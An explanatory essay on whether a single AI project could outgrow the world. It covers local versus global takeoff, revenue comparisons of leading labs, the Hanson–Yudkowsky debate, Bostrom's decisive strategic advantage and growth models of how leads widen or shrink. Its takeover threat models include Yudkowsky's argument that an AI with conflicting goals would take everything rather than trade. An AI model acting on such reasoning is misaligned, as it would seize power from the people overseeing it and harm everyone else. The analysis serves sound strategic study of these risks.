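# Could a single AI project outgrow the rest of the world's research and economy?

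## What would it mean for one project to outgrow everyone else?

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond it. A local takeoff is very fast progress that happens mostly inside one project, such as a company's laboratory or a government programme, and leaves all other projects behind. A global takeoff is very fast progress that many projects share because they trade with, copy and compete with one another. The world may change just as quickly in both cases, but they differ in who holds the most capable systems during the change and whether anyone else has systems close enough in capability to give them bargaining power.

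Whether a takeoff is local is a separate question from how fast it is. A takeoff could last ten years and still be local if one project kept every important step to itself. If each step reached all the projects within days, even a takeoff lasting a few months could be global. Some writers measure speed by the time between human-level and vastly superhuman systems, and others by how long the world economy takes to double.

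The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The usual phrase today is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. Good's reasoning leaves open whether the explosion would happen in one building or across an industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued over that question with the economist Robin Hanson since 2008, and his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) opens with Good's passage and has a section on local versus distributed explosions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's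 book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage" for what a local explosion might lead to. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the definition, under which an actor has this advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

### Two thresholds

"Outgrow" can refer to AI research or to the economy, and people often switch between the two meanings in the same argument. A project crosses the research threshold when it makes more AI progress than all its rivals combined, and the output threshold when it produces more than half of the world's goods and services, as measured by gross domestic product (GDP).

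The research threshold is hard to measure because progress does not simply add up across projects. If five labs each find the same training trick, the field has found one trick. The fair comparison therefore sets the leader (the project with the most capable AI) against its followers (the projects trying to catch up) as though the followers had pooled everything they know. This is a harder test than staying ahead of the nearest rival, because a leader could move faster than any single follower and still move more slowly than all of them combined. Followers do partly pool their knowledge, since they publish, hire from one another and copy.

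Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an argument about trade to set the threshold at half of world output. It assumes that once AI can do most work, growth becomes superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises over time, and that a larger economy then grows faster than a smaller one. If a country with a quarter of world output closed its borders to trade, a trading bloc with the other three quarters would outgrow it. A country with more than half could refuse all trade and still outgrow the rest of the world, and it could use that option to set the terms of any trade it accepted. The argument does not hold under ordinary exponential growth, because two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same ratio. Forethought calls its post speculative and concedes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth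 by much.

A project could cross the research threshold and remain a tiny part of the economy. AI research needs able minds and chips for experiments, while world output also needs mines, power lines, factories, lorries and people to work them. Forethought estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, spread among a great many owners. A lab with a monopoly on the best AI would control nearly all of the world's high-quality cognitive labour (mental work by people or AI systems) and almost none of that capital. Even if the lab designed a better battery every week, somebody would still have to mine the lithium and build the cells. As long as other firms owned the plants, they would keep part of the income and learn something about batteries.

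A decisive strategic advantage also doesn't strictly require reaching the output threshold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a military route, in which the leader's AI designs weapons and defences so good that the leader can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. A project might manage that while its share of world output was still small. Forethought instead asks whether an actor could reach the same position through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm.

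Much also depends on whether a company, a country or a trading bloc pulls ahead. The research threshold applies most naturally to a company, since companies run today's leading projects, and a company can decide for itself what to sell and what to withhold. A country starts with a far larger share of world output, but its government would have to stop rival domestic firms from selling abroad. A trading bloc may not need to increase its share at all, since Forethought counts the United States and its allies as already producing more than half of world output. Their difficulty would be agreeing to leave other countries behind and keeping to that policy.

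### Three ways to measure a lead

People may mean any of three quantities by a "lead" in AI. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the leader scores 130 today on a test of AI ability, a follower scores 100, and the leader passed 100 six months ago.

- The calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present capability, is six months.
- The capability gap, the difference in capability at one moment, is 30 points.
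- The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. It depends on the follower's speed. At 5 points a month, the pace at which the leader covered the same ground, it is six months. A follower that can copy the leader's methods might manage 10 points a month, and then it is three.

Suppose the leader now speeds up to 10 points a month, while the follower still reaches each score exactly six months after the leader. After six months, the leader scores 190 and the follower 130. The capability gap has doubled to 60 points, but the calendar lag is still six months. Someone who measures the gap in points can therefore report that it is widening, while someone who measures it in time can report that the follower is keeping pace, and both can be right.

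Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. In a contest of cyberattack and defence between two systems, the capability gap at the time probably matters most. Catch-up time is a better guide to whether a lead can last, because it reflects whatever the follower gains by copying.

### How large the leading labs are now

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicise a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. Anthropic stated a run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026 in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's figure is less well sourced. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal, whose story appears as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), that the company ended November with a run rate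 of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. Both run rates are unaudited. In the three months to September, both companies earned revenue at a somewhat lower rate. OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cautions that the two firms have historically calculated revenue differently.

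The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected in April that world output for 2026 would be $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on the IMF's October update, puts it at a little over $128 trillion. The table compares the labs with that total and includes the United States for reference. The number of doublings a lab would need to reach half of world output depends on whether it takes over existing production or adds to it. If it took over existing production, it would need $64 trillion. If it added new output while everyone else's stayed constant, it would need to match the rest of the world's output, about $128 trillion.

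| | Per year | Share of $128 trillion | Doublings to $64 trillion | Doublings to match the rest of the world at its present size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (revenue) | $50 billion | 0.04% | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Anthropic (revenue) | $81 billion | 0.06% | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Both labs | $131 billion | 0.10% | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| United States (GDP) | $32.6 trillion | 25.5% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The labs' rows overstate their output because revenue includes money that goes to suppliers, whereas GDP counts only the value that each producer adds. Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense, and the company made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Much of what its customers pay is therefore output of the cloud and chip companies that supply it. Customers may also gain more from AI than they pay for it, but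 the output threshold covers only what the project itself produces.

Ten doublings is a thousandfold increase, and Anthropic's revenue doubled nearly seven times in two years, from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025. Growth has slowed since. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 47% above the second, after a rise of more than 140% the quarter before. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would double about every five and a half months and grow 800-fold, or 9.6 doublings, in a little over four years. This is close to worthless as a forecast, because a lab's revenue is its customers' spending, and customers cannot multiply their spending by 800 in four years unless the economy around them is itself exploding. Anthropic also warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. The arithmetic does show that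 a firm could do most of the world's AI research while earning less than a thousandth of the world's income, so we can infer very little about the output threshold from evidence about the research threshold alone.

### The claim, and what has to hold for it

Amadori and colleagues surveyed expert statements about advanced AI and sorted them into three doctrines. The view that one project could outgrow the rest belongs to what they call the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research, the supply of human experts no longer limits the pace. If chips or electricity run short, AI may ease the shortage by designing faster chips and speeding up their production. The pace then depends only on how good the best available AI is at AI research, so the project with the best AI moves fastest. Any gap "could only grow over time", and a project that reached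 this point with a small lead could turn it into an insurmountable one.

Several people close to the industry have made versions of this claim. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on turning a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". They also quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if it spans the step from human-level to superhuman systems. And they cite a pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

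The pitch deck's forecast at least had dates, and the early evidence does not favour it. During 2026 OpenAI fell behind Anthropic by some measures, recovered ground with its GPT-6 models, and then stalled when GPT-6.2 got a lukewarm reception. That looks more like a contest than one company pulling away, but the evidence is weak because revenue follows capability only loosely and the "subsequent cycles" have hardly begun.

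Other experts reject the doctrine for one of two reasons. The group Amadori and colleagues call the replacement camp expects AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the balance of power between states. The extinction camp largely accepts the forecast of rapid progress but denies that the winner would keep control of what it built.

The claim that any gap can only widen depends on a chain of conditions, and the research threshold needs the first three of these:

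- **A strong internal loop.** Each improvement in the leader's AI has to bring the next one sooner, and has to go on doing so after the easy ideas have run out. In the numerical example above, the leader must keep accelerating; a single jump from 5 to 10 points a month is not enough.
- **Weak diffusion.** Diffusion is the passage of knowledge from leader to followers by any route, lawful or not. If followers can copy quickly, the leader's discoveries speed them up too, and catch-up time stays short however steep the leader's curve. Of the objections that Forethought considers to the idea of outgrowing the world, this is the one it finds fairly convincing.
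- **Enough compute.** Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. Automated researchers need it to think at all and need more of it for their experiments. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, or about eleven years of revenue at its October run rate.
- **A route into the physical economy.** The output threshold cannot do without it, since the leader has to turn designs into goods, in plants that it owns or on terms that it sets.

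The dominance doctrine relies on this last condition earlier than it seems to. Its proponents reply that AI will relieve a shortage of chips by designing better ones and producing them faster, but this already depends on industry outside the laboratory. The design for a faster chip doesn't help the leader's research until somebody manufactures it, and manufacturing advanced chips requires specialised firms in several countries. The leading AI labs own none of these firms.

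## Why did early thinkers disagree about whether growth would be local?

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI project could do without the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of an in-person debate from 2011. "Foom" stood for a jump in ability, over weeks or hours, that would leave one AI far smarter than anything else around. Both thought machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster. Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself and leave the rest behind.

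### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with a venture capitalist reading a business plan from UberTool, a company that makes tools for making tools. Tools that help improve each other can set off a burst of rapid improvement if the loop between them is short and strong. UberTool plans to sell a few minor patents and keep everything important for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

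The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart never claimed that his group would take over the world, but Hanson thought that conditions for a plan like UberTool's could hardly have been better. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up among a large community of builders and users.

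A firm that keeps its best tools to itself has only its own staff to find their faults. Hanson saw a similar dependence on other people in the Industrial Revolution. He guessed that it began when the economy grew large and dense enough to support networks of specialists. Scientific thinking had appeared in many earlier times and places but had little effect by itself. If growth comes from specialists using one another's work, a firm that leaves the network loses part of what made it productive.

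Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Leads tend to be large when past wins help a firm win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They tend to be small when firms buy from one another, since the winner's gains then reach its suppliers, and when information leaks or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought this, together with the advantage from past wins, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

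### A mind that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky distinguished a designer from the things it designs. Natural selection designs animals, but animals hardly ever change how natural selection works. People invent sciences and machines using much the same brain that the first farmers had. Occasionally an invention does improve the designer, as sexual reproduction did in biology and science did in human history, and progress is faster afterwards. An AI that understood its own program well enough to rewrite it would have no fixed part left, so each gain in its ability to design would go into the next redesign. Yudkowsky therefore thought past growth curves were a poor guide to how such an AI would grow, because they came from designers whose own ability had barely changed.

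Yudkowsky developed the point in his technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, using the example of Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every year and a half. If the engineers' minds ran a million times faster, so that a year of thinking took them 31 seconds, he saw no reason to expect that they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, adds that other inputs would set the pace at such speeds, including factories, which would not speed up along with the engineers. Yudkowsky expected better mental design to matter more than speed. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he thought most of the difference in ability came from how it works.

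One worry is that each round of self-improvement might need exponentially more effort than the last. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection, under roughly constant pressure, had produced humans without taking exponentially longer over each step. This is some evidence that brain design did not get rapidly harder up to human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens above that level.

Hanson mainly objected that Yudkowsky had built a new theory without testing it. If changes to the designer matter most, the largest accelerations in history should coincide with them. Hanson compared the three strongest recent transitions (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) and found that growth had sped up by similar amounts each time. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He added that an AI might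 be free to change its own design and still lack the wisdom to change it usefully. Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks about history. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to cause an acceleration if past ones had not.

Even a rapidly improving AI would not produce a local takeoff if its discoveries spread. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why they would not spread. First, the AI projects of 2008 had such different designs that a change to one system's program would not work in another, so an AI could modify itself far more easily than it could sell the modification to a rival. Second, if an AI's goals conflicted with human ones and it alone had a technology, it would compare the gains from trade, which he gave an illustrative value of 10, with the gains from taking everything, which he valued at 1,000.

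Yudkowsky distinguished three technological landscapes. In a smooth one, no participant can pull far ahead, even if none of them share anything. In a steep one, a participant can pull far ahead, but sharing prevents it. In one with cliffs, a single further discovery lets its owner take over, whatever the participants shared before. He thought the landscape was steep for advanced nanotechnology and had cliffs for AI. Hanson thought any large technology could become a winner-take-all race if enough people expected one, because each side would then refuse to cooperate for fear of the other. He had not yet seen Yudkowsky give an argument that AI was special that did not depend on this fear.

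### Thousands of small insights, or about ten

Much of the disagreement about locality was over the size and number of the discoveries that separate weak AI from strong AI. Yudkowsky estimated "about ten", and at one point allowed that one or two important ones might be enough. Hanson believed that insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones, and that large ones in AI had been too rare to plan around.

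A hypothetical case shows why the number of discoveries needed matters. Twenty equally productive labs share all their discoveries until one stops sharing, and its AI makes it ten times as productive. If progress consists of many small discoveries, that lab makes ten units of progress for every nineteen the others make combined. It would need to become more than nineteen times as productive to outpace them. But if a working system requires ten insights and every lab already has nine, the lab that finds the tenth has a working system. The others can't build one until they find or steal the missing insight, however much they refine their designs.

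Hanson's side of this example assumes that a lab that stops sharing also loses access to the others' work. Yudkowsky noticed that such a lab could keep reading what the others publish while it accumulates "private advantages". In the twenty-lab case, the closed lab would then have its own ten units plus the others' nineteen, and it would draw ahead without being nineteen times as productive. The others could prevent this only by closing up too or by learning the closed lab's secrets. So a field made of many small insights favours the other labs only if they can learn the leader's discoveries about as easily as the leader can learn theirs.

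### Bostrom's estimate of the frontrunner's chances

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took up the same question in 2014 by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together. For anything in between, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

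To estimate the usual gap, he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country followed the first after about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The gap was about four months each for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month for human spaceflight. Spying and public information often helped the country that was behind. These were state projects that needed rockets or bomb materials, so their gaps may be longer than the gap for an invention that is mostly software.

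Bostrom accepted that imitation holds a leader back, but he did not think that the effect must grow with the lead. A project that falls far enough behind may be unable to use the leader's advances, because they depend on technology it doesn't have. An AI might also leak less information than a human organisation, since it has no employees who might resign in anger or join a rival.

Bostrom's reasoning about a moderate takeoff relies on the crossover, his term for the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world together. In one model, ability *I* grows at the rate (*c* + *I*) × *I*, where *c* is a constant effort from people and the second *I* means that improvement gets easier as the system gets better. At first, while the AI contributes little, ability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the AI's effort equals the people's.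 The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom offered this only as an illustration and expected physical limits to break the pattern.

Bostrom gave the example of a one-year takeoff, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, in which the leader starts six months ahead of the follower. The leader reaches strong superintelligence after 12 months, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlapped.

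The example assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If copying halved the follower's time to the crossover, the follower would get there after ten and a half months, before the leader had finished, and could reach superintelligence about six weeks behind. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on this chapter, Katja Grace pointed out another difficulty. Before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. A leader would then gain little on the field until late in the process, and would have to keep its six-month lead until then.

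### The slightly worse version

The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasoned that it is easier to figure out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected somebody to build a slightly worse AI before anybody built an incredibly intelligent one, and expected that earlier AI to already be transforming the economy and military power. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. He forecast that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in one year. A doubling now takes about 25 years.

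This argument is about whether growth would be smooth, and it needs a further step to show that growth would not be local, because the slightly worse version might be the leader's own previous model. Growth becomes shared if that version is already worth a great deal of money, because other firms then have time and reason to build or buy something similar. Many firms would then be nearly level with the leader when the next advance began.

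Christiano's remarks in the reading group help explain why he found a sudden takeover by one firm hard to believe. He said that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times as productive. Its output would be $10 trillion, a little under 8% of the present world economy. He allowed one exception, in which the ability to do AI research abruptly went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then end up with 90%, but only if the change took almost everyone else by surprise.

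Yudkowsky argued that useful precursors need not come first. No slightly worse atomic bomb gave warning of the real one. The step from monkeys to chimpanzees multiplied the number of neurons by about four and changed little, but a similar step from chimpanzees to humans produced a species that took over the planet. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains went unused until selection happened to favor them. AI companies constantly look for such gains because they can sell them. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a gradual takeoff may leave one project far ahead.

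### How the predictions have fared

About fifteen years after the debate, a reviewer searched its 700 pages for claims that later events could test and published the results as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The table gives the reviewer's verdicts.

| Question in the debate | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
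| Which will come first, AI software or computer copies of human brains? | AI software | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily pass on what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help the others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Which matters more, better algorithms or more compute? | Algorithms | Compute and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
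| Does AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Little of it | Much of it | Too unclear to call |
| Will progress come from a few insights or many? | About ten | Many, mostly small | Depends on the reading, though Hanson if the question is about the work involved |

The reviewer gave Hanson a slight overall advantage. The three points for Hanson bear directly on whether growth would be local, while the two clear points for Yudkowsky, on Cyc and brain copies, concern the route to AI and have little to do with locality. AI research did converge on one family of designs, neural networks, and largely on a single type, the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can help every lab that builds language models, and often those working on images or speech as well. In 2008 Yudkowsky saw AI projects as mutually unintelligible and expected them to stay that way.

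Commenters on the review objected that it had scored the wrong thing. They took Yudkowsky to mean what an AI learns about the world and about solving problems, which a modern system holds in its trained parameters. Labs share training methods, but they usually train each large model from scratch. Averaging the parameters of two language models works only if both started from the same point and shared the early part of their training. Other commenters replied that hobbyists were already using GPT-4's answers to teach its skills to smaller models, a form of distillation. Hanson has the stronger case on methods, but the commenters who objected have a fair point about learned skills, since a rival has to extract these from the leader's model and cannot get them by reading a paper.

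Yudkowsky's claims about compute have held up poorly. He guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. One commenter estimated that compute per training run grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, while better algorithms brought a 44-fold gain. Others replied that the extra compute would have been useless without the new algorithms, which is true but doesn't make the desktop estimate more plausible. The need for so much compute counts against local growth in two ways: it rules out the lone AI in a basement that Yudkowsky often used as his example, and it makes a leader depend on whoever supplies the chips. But it also favors local growth by limiting the leader's rivals to those who can pay for the compute.

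The dispute over human knowledge has evidence on each side. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his view, because it learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson thought this was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models, which are far more general, learned from a large share of everything people have written. That fits Hanson's view better, although much of this text is available to every lab and so gives none of them a lead.

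Yudkowsky does not think the record on compute refutes his view. In a later conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he attributed the field's reliance on huge amounts of compute to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to any basic fact about computer science. By 2023 he was calling for an international ban on very large clusters of AI chips, which the reviewer took as a sign that he had partly changed his mind. But the two positions are compatible. If human researchers need enormous compute because they are not clever enough to do without it, a cleverer AI researcher might need much less, and the leading project could stop depending on outside suppliers just when it mattered.

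The years that the reviewer scored cannot test that idea, because people were still doing nearly all the AI research. Hanson's better record on sharing and compute is a reason to expect that AI-driven research will begin in several projects with similar methods and chips. It is a weaker guide to what happens once AI systems do most of the research, which was always the main subject of Yudkowsky's case.

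## When does a head start widen, and when does it shrink?

Even if AI-driven research begins in several projects at once, one of them will be ahead. Whether its head start then widens or shrinks depends partly on the shape of the growth curve and partly on whether each project's speed comes from its own earlier progress or from progress that reaches everyone. The arithmetic is simplest when nothing passes between the competitors, as with two economies that neither trade nor copy each other.

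### Two economies with no contact

Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies growing at the same percentage rate keep the same ratio of output. In Forethought's example, the United States produces eight times as much as the United Kingdom. If both doubled every 30 years, the United States would still produce eight times as much after a century, though the gap in dollars would have grown tenfold. The United Kingdom would also stay 90 years behind, because an eightfold difference is three doublings. The leader can increase its proportional lead only by growing at a higher rate, and exponential growth doesn't give a large economy a higher rate than a small one.

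Hyperbolic growth does, because the growth rate rises with size. The formula is:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*0 / (1 − *k* × *Y*0 × *t*)

Here *Y*(*t*) is output after *t* years, *Y*0 is output at the start, and *k* is a constant. At any moment, the economy's yearly growth rate is *k* times its output. If *k* is 0.01 a year and the two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger grows at 2% a year at first and the smaller at 1%, and both rates rise from there.

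| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate at that moment | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 20% | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 50 the denominator reaches zero for the larger economy, and the formula gives infinite output. The smaller economy has just reached 2, the size at which the larger one began. It is still 50 years behind, even though the ratio of their sizes has grown from 2 to more than 51.

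The usual reason for expecting growth to rise with size is that ideas don't get used up. A discovery can help a million people as easily as a thousand, and a million people make more discoveries. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) turned this into a model in which, for most of history, the population growth rate is proportional to population size, which is the hyperbolic formula. Kremer also found that among societies with no possibility of technological contact, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. Romer's *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* reached a similar result in theory, that large countries may always grow faster than small ones if knowledge has increasing returns. Forethought expects AI to add a stronger loop, in which an economy spends its output on more AI and robot labour, which produces more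 output.

Kremer's comparison works because the societies were isolated. Once ideas cross borders, growth depends on the size of the whole group exchanging them, so a small member of a large group can grow as fast as the rest. Trade has a similar effect.

An economy's growth rate can also fall as it gets larger, and then a head start shrinks even in isolation. Suppose the same two economies each add 0.01 to their output every year. After 100 years they stand at 3 and 2, a ratio of 1.5, and after 1,000 years at 12 and 11. The smaller economy stays 100 years behind, but by then it is only about 8% smaller.

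One equation covers all of these cases. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the growth rate as *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is the size of the economy, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. Growth is exponential when *B* is 0, hyperbolic in the sense of the table when *B* is 1, and slowing when *B* is below 0. Roodman fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE and got a *B* of 0.55. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%, whereas a *B* of 1 would double it. A leader would still pull away, but less steeply. By the time the larger economy had grown fivefold, it would be about four times the size of the smaller one, compared with six times if *B* were 1.

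The same question arises for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term self-sustaining acceleration for the case where algorithms improve at a faster rate as they get better, while outside inputs such as staff and compute stay fixed. This means *B* is above 0 for algorithms.

### What a lag is worth

The calendar lag stayed the same in each of these isolated cases. If an economy's growth rate depends only on its own size, and follows the same law as the leader's, it must repeat the leader's path some years later. The ratio of their sizes is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown during the lag.

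A fixed lead in time therefore gives a larger lead in output when growth is faster. If output doubles every 25 years, as the world economy's does now, an economy that is six months ahead is about 1.4% larger. If output doubles every year, it is about 40% larger. If output doubles every month, six months is six doublings, so it is 64 times as large.

When growth is faster, the same ratio between two economies corresponds to a shorter lag. The American economy is eight times the size of Britain's, which is a 90-year lead if both double every 30 years. If some outside cause made both double every month, the ratio would still be eight, but Britain would soon be only three months behind.

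How a head start changes depends on why growth is speeding up. If each competitor speeds up because of its own progress, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time, but the ratio between their levels grows. If a common cause speeds everyone up at once, the ratio stays the same and the time lag shrinks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, first overlooked this difference, and his later correction explains clearly why it matters.

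### Kokotajlo's argument and the step he withdrew

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's view that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many projects improving side by side. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He began with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and he thought Germany in 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, changes that used to take 30 years take between 3 years and 0.3 years (less than four months), so a lead of that length should be enough for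 such a conquest.

He also had to explain how a project could build such a lead when the rest of the world combined makes more discoveries than it does. In his toy model, each project decides whether to publish or hoard each discovery, and can use everything published plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard, like the closed lab that Yudkowsky described, can then pull ahead of each rival without crossing the research threshold.

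Kokotajlo thought a project could hoard in this way for several years, funded by investors, a parent company or a government. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which he expected to speed up far less than research. He noted that the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with spies inside the programme.

One reader objected that Germany in 1939 depended on trade for its fuel and steel, and that the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. Another pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from great powers, which were already a sizeable part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would need some 17 doublings to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's income when he landed there, and ruled the country three years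 later. That is a fair reply about conquest, but it doesn't answer the point about doublings, because Cortés did not outgrow Mexico.

Kokotajlo found a flaw in the argument himself and withdrew part of it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. In the same way, if every project hoards all its ideas, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. But if the leading project discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public work, most of its acceleration is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks sharply.

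A project's lead can grow in units of progress while shrinking in time. Two projects each advance 1 unit a year, and the leader is 3 units, or three years, ahead. Then published research and tools that anyone can buy begin to carry both forward at 9 units a year, and the leader adds 1 unit a year of its own. A year later the follower has advanced 9 units and the leader 10, so the gap has widened from 3 units to 4. But the leader now covers 10 units a year, so it passed the follower's current position only 0.4 years ago. Its lead in time has fallen from three years to less than five months.

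The same numbers can be applied to Kokotajlo's original case. At the old pace, a 30-year lead was 30 units. After a tenfold speed-up, a three-year lead is enough, as he had said, but only because the leader now covers 30 units in three years. The leader in the example is just 4 units ahead. Kokotajlo had assumed that its three-year lead would survive the speed-up and so automatically become 30 units. In the review, he judged that if the leader made only a small fraction of the general progress, holding a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching one into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

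Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology. He also thought that a company making 30% of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead.

### How much the leader has to make and keep

The calendar lag shrinks when the follower covers a stretch of ground faster than the leader did, and grows when it covers the ground more slowly. In the example, the leader took three years to cover the 3 units that separated the projects. The follower covers them in four months, which leaves it four months behind. The leader covered the ground after that at 10 units a year, and the follower covers it at 9, so the lag grows by a tenth of a year every year. At that rate, the leader would need about 27 years to get its three-year lead back.

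If the leader made 5 of its 10 units itself and kept them to itself, it would recover the three-year lead in a little under five and a half years. If it made and kept 9 of them, the follower would still be moving at its old pace of 1 unit a year, and the lag would never fall below three years. The outcome depends on the share of total progress that the leader makes itself and keeps, or more strictly, the share of the leader's progress that the follower fails to match, because followers make discoveries too.

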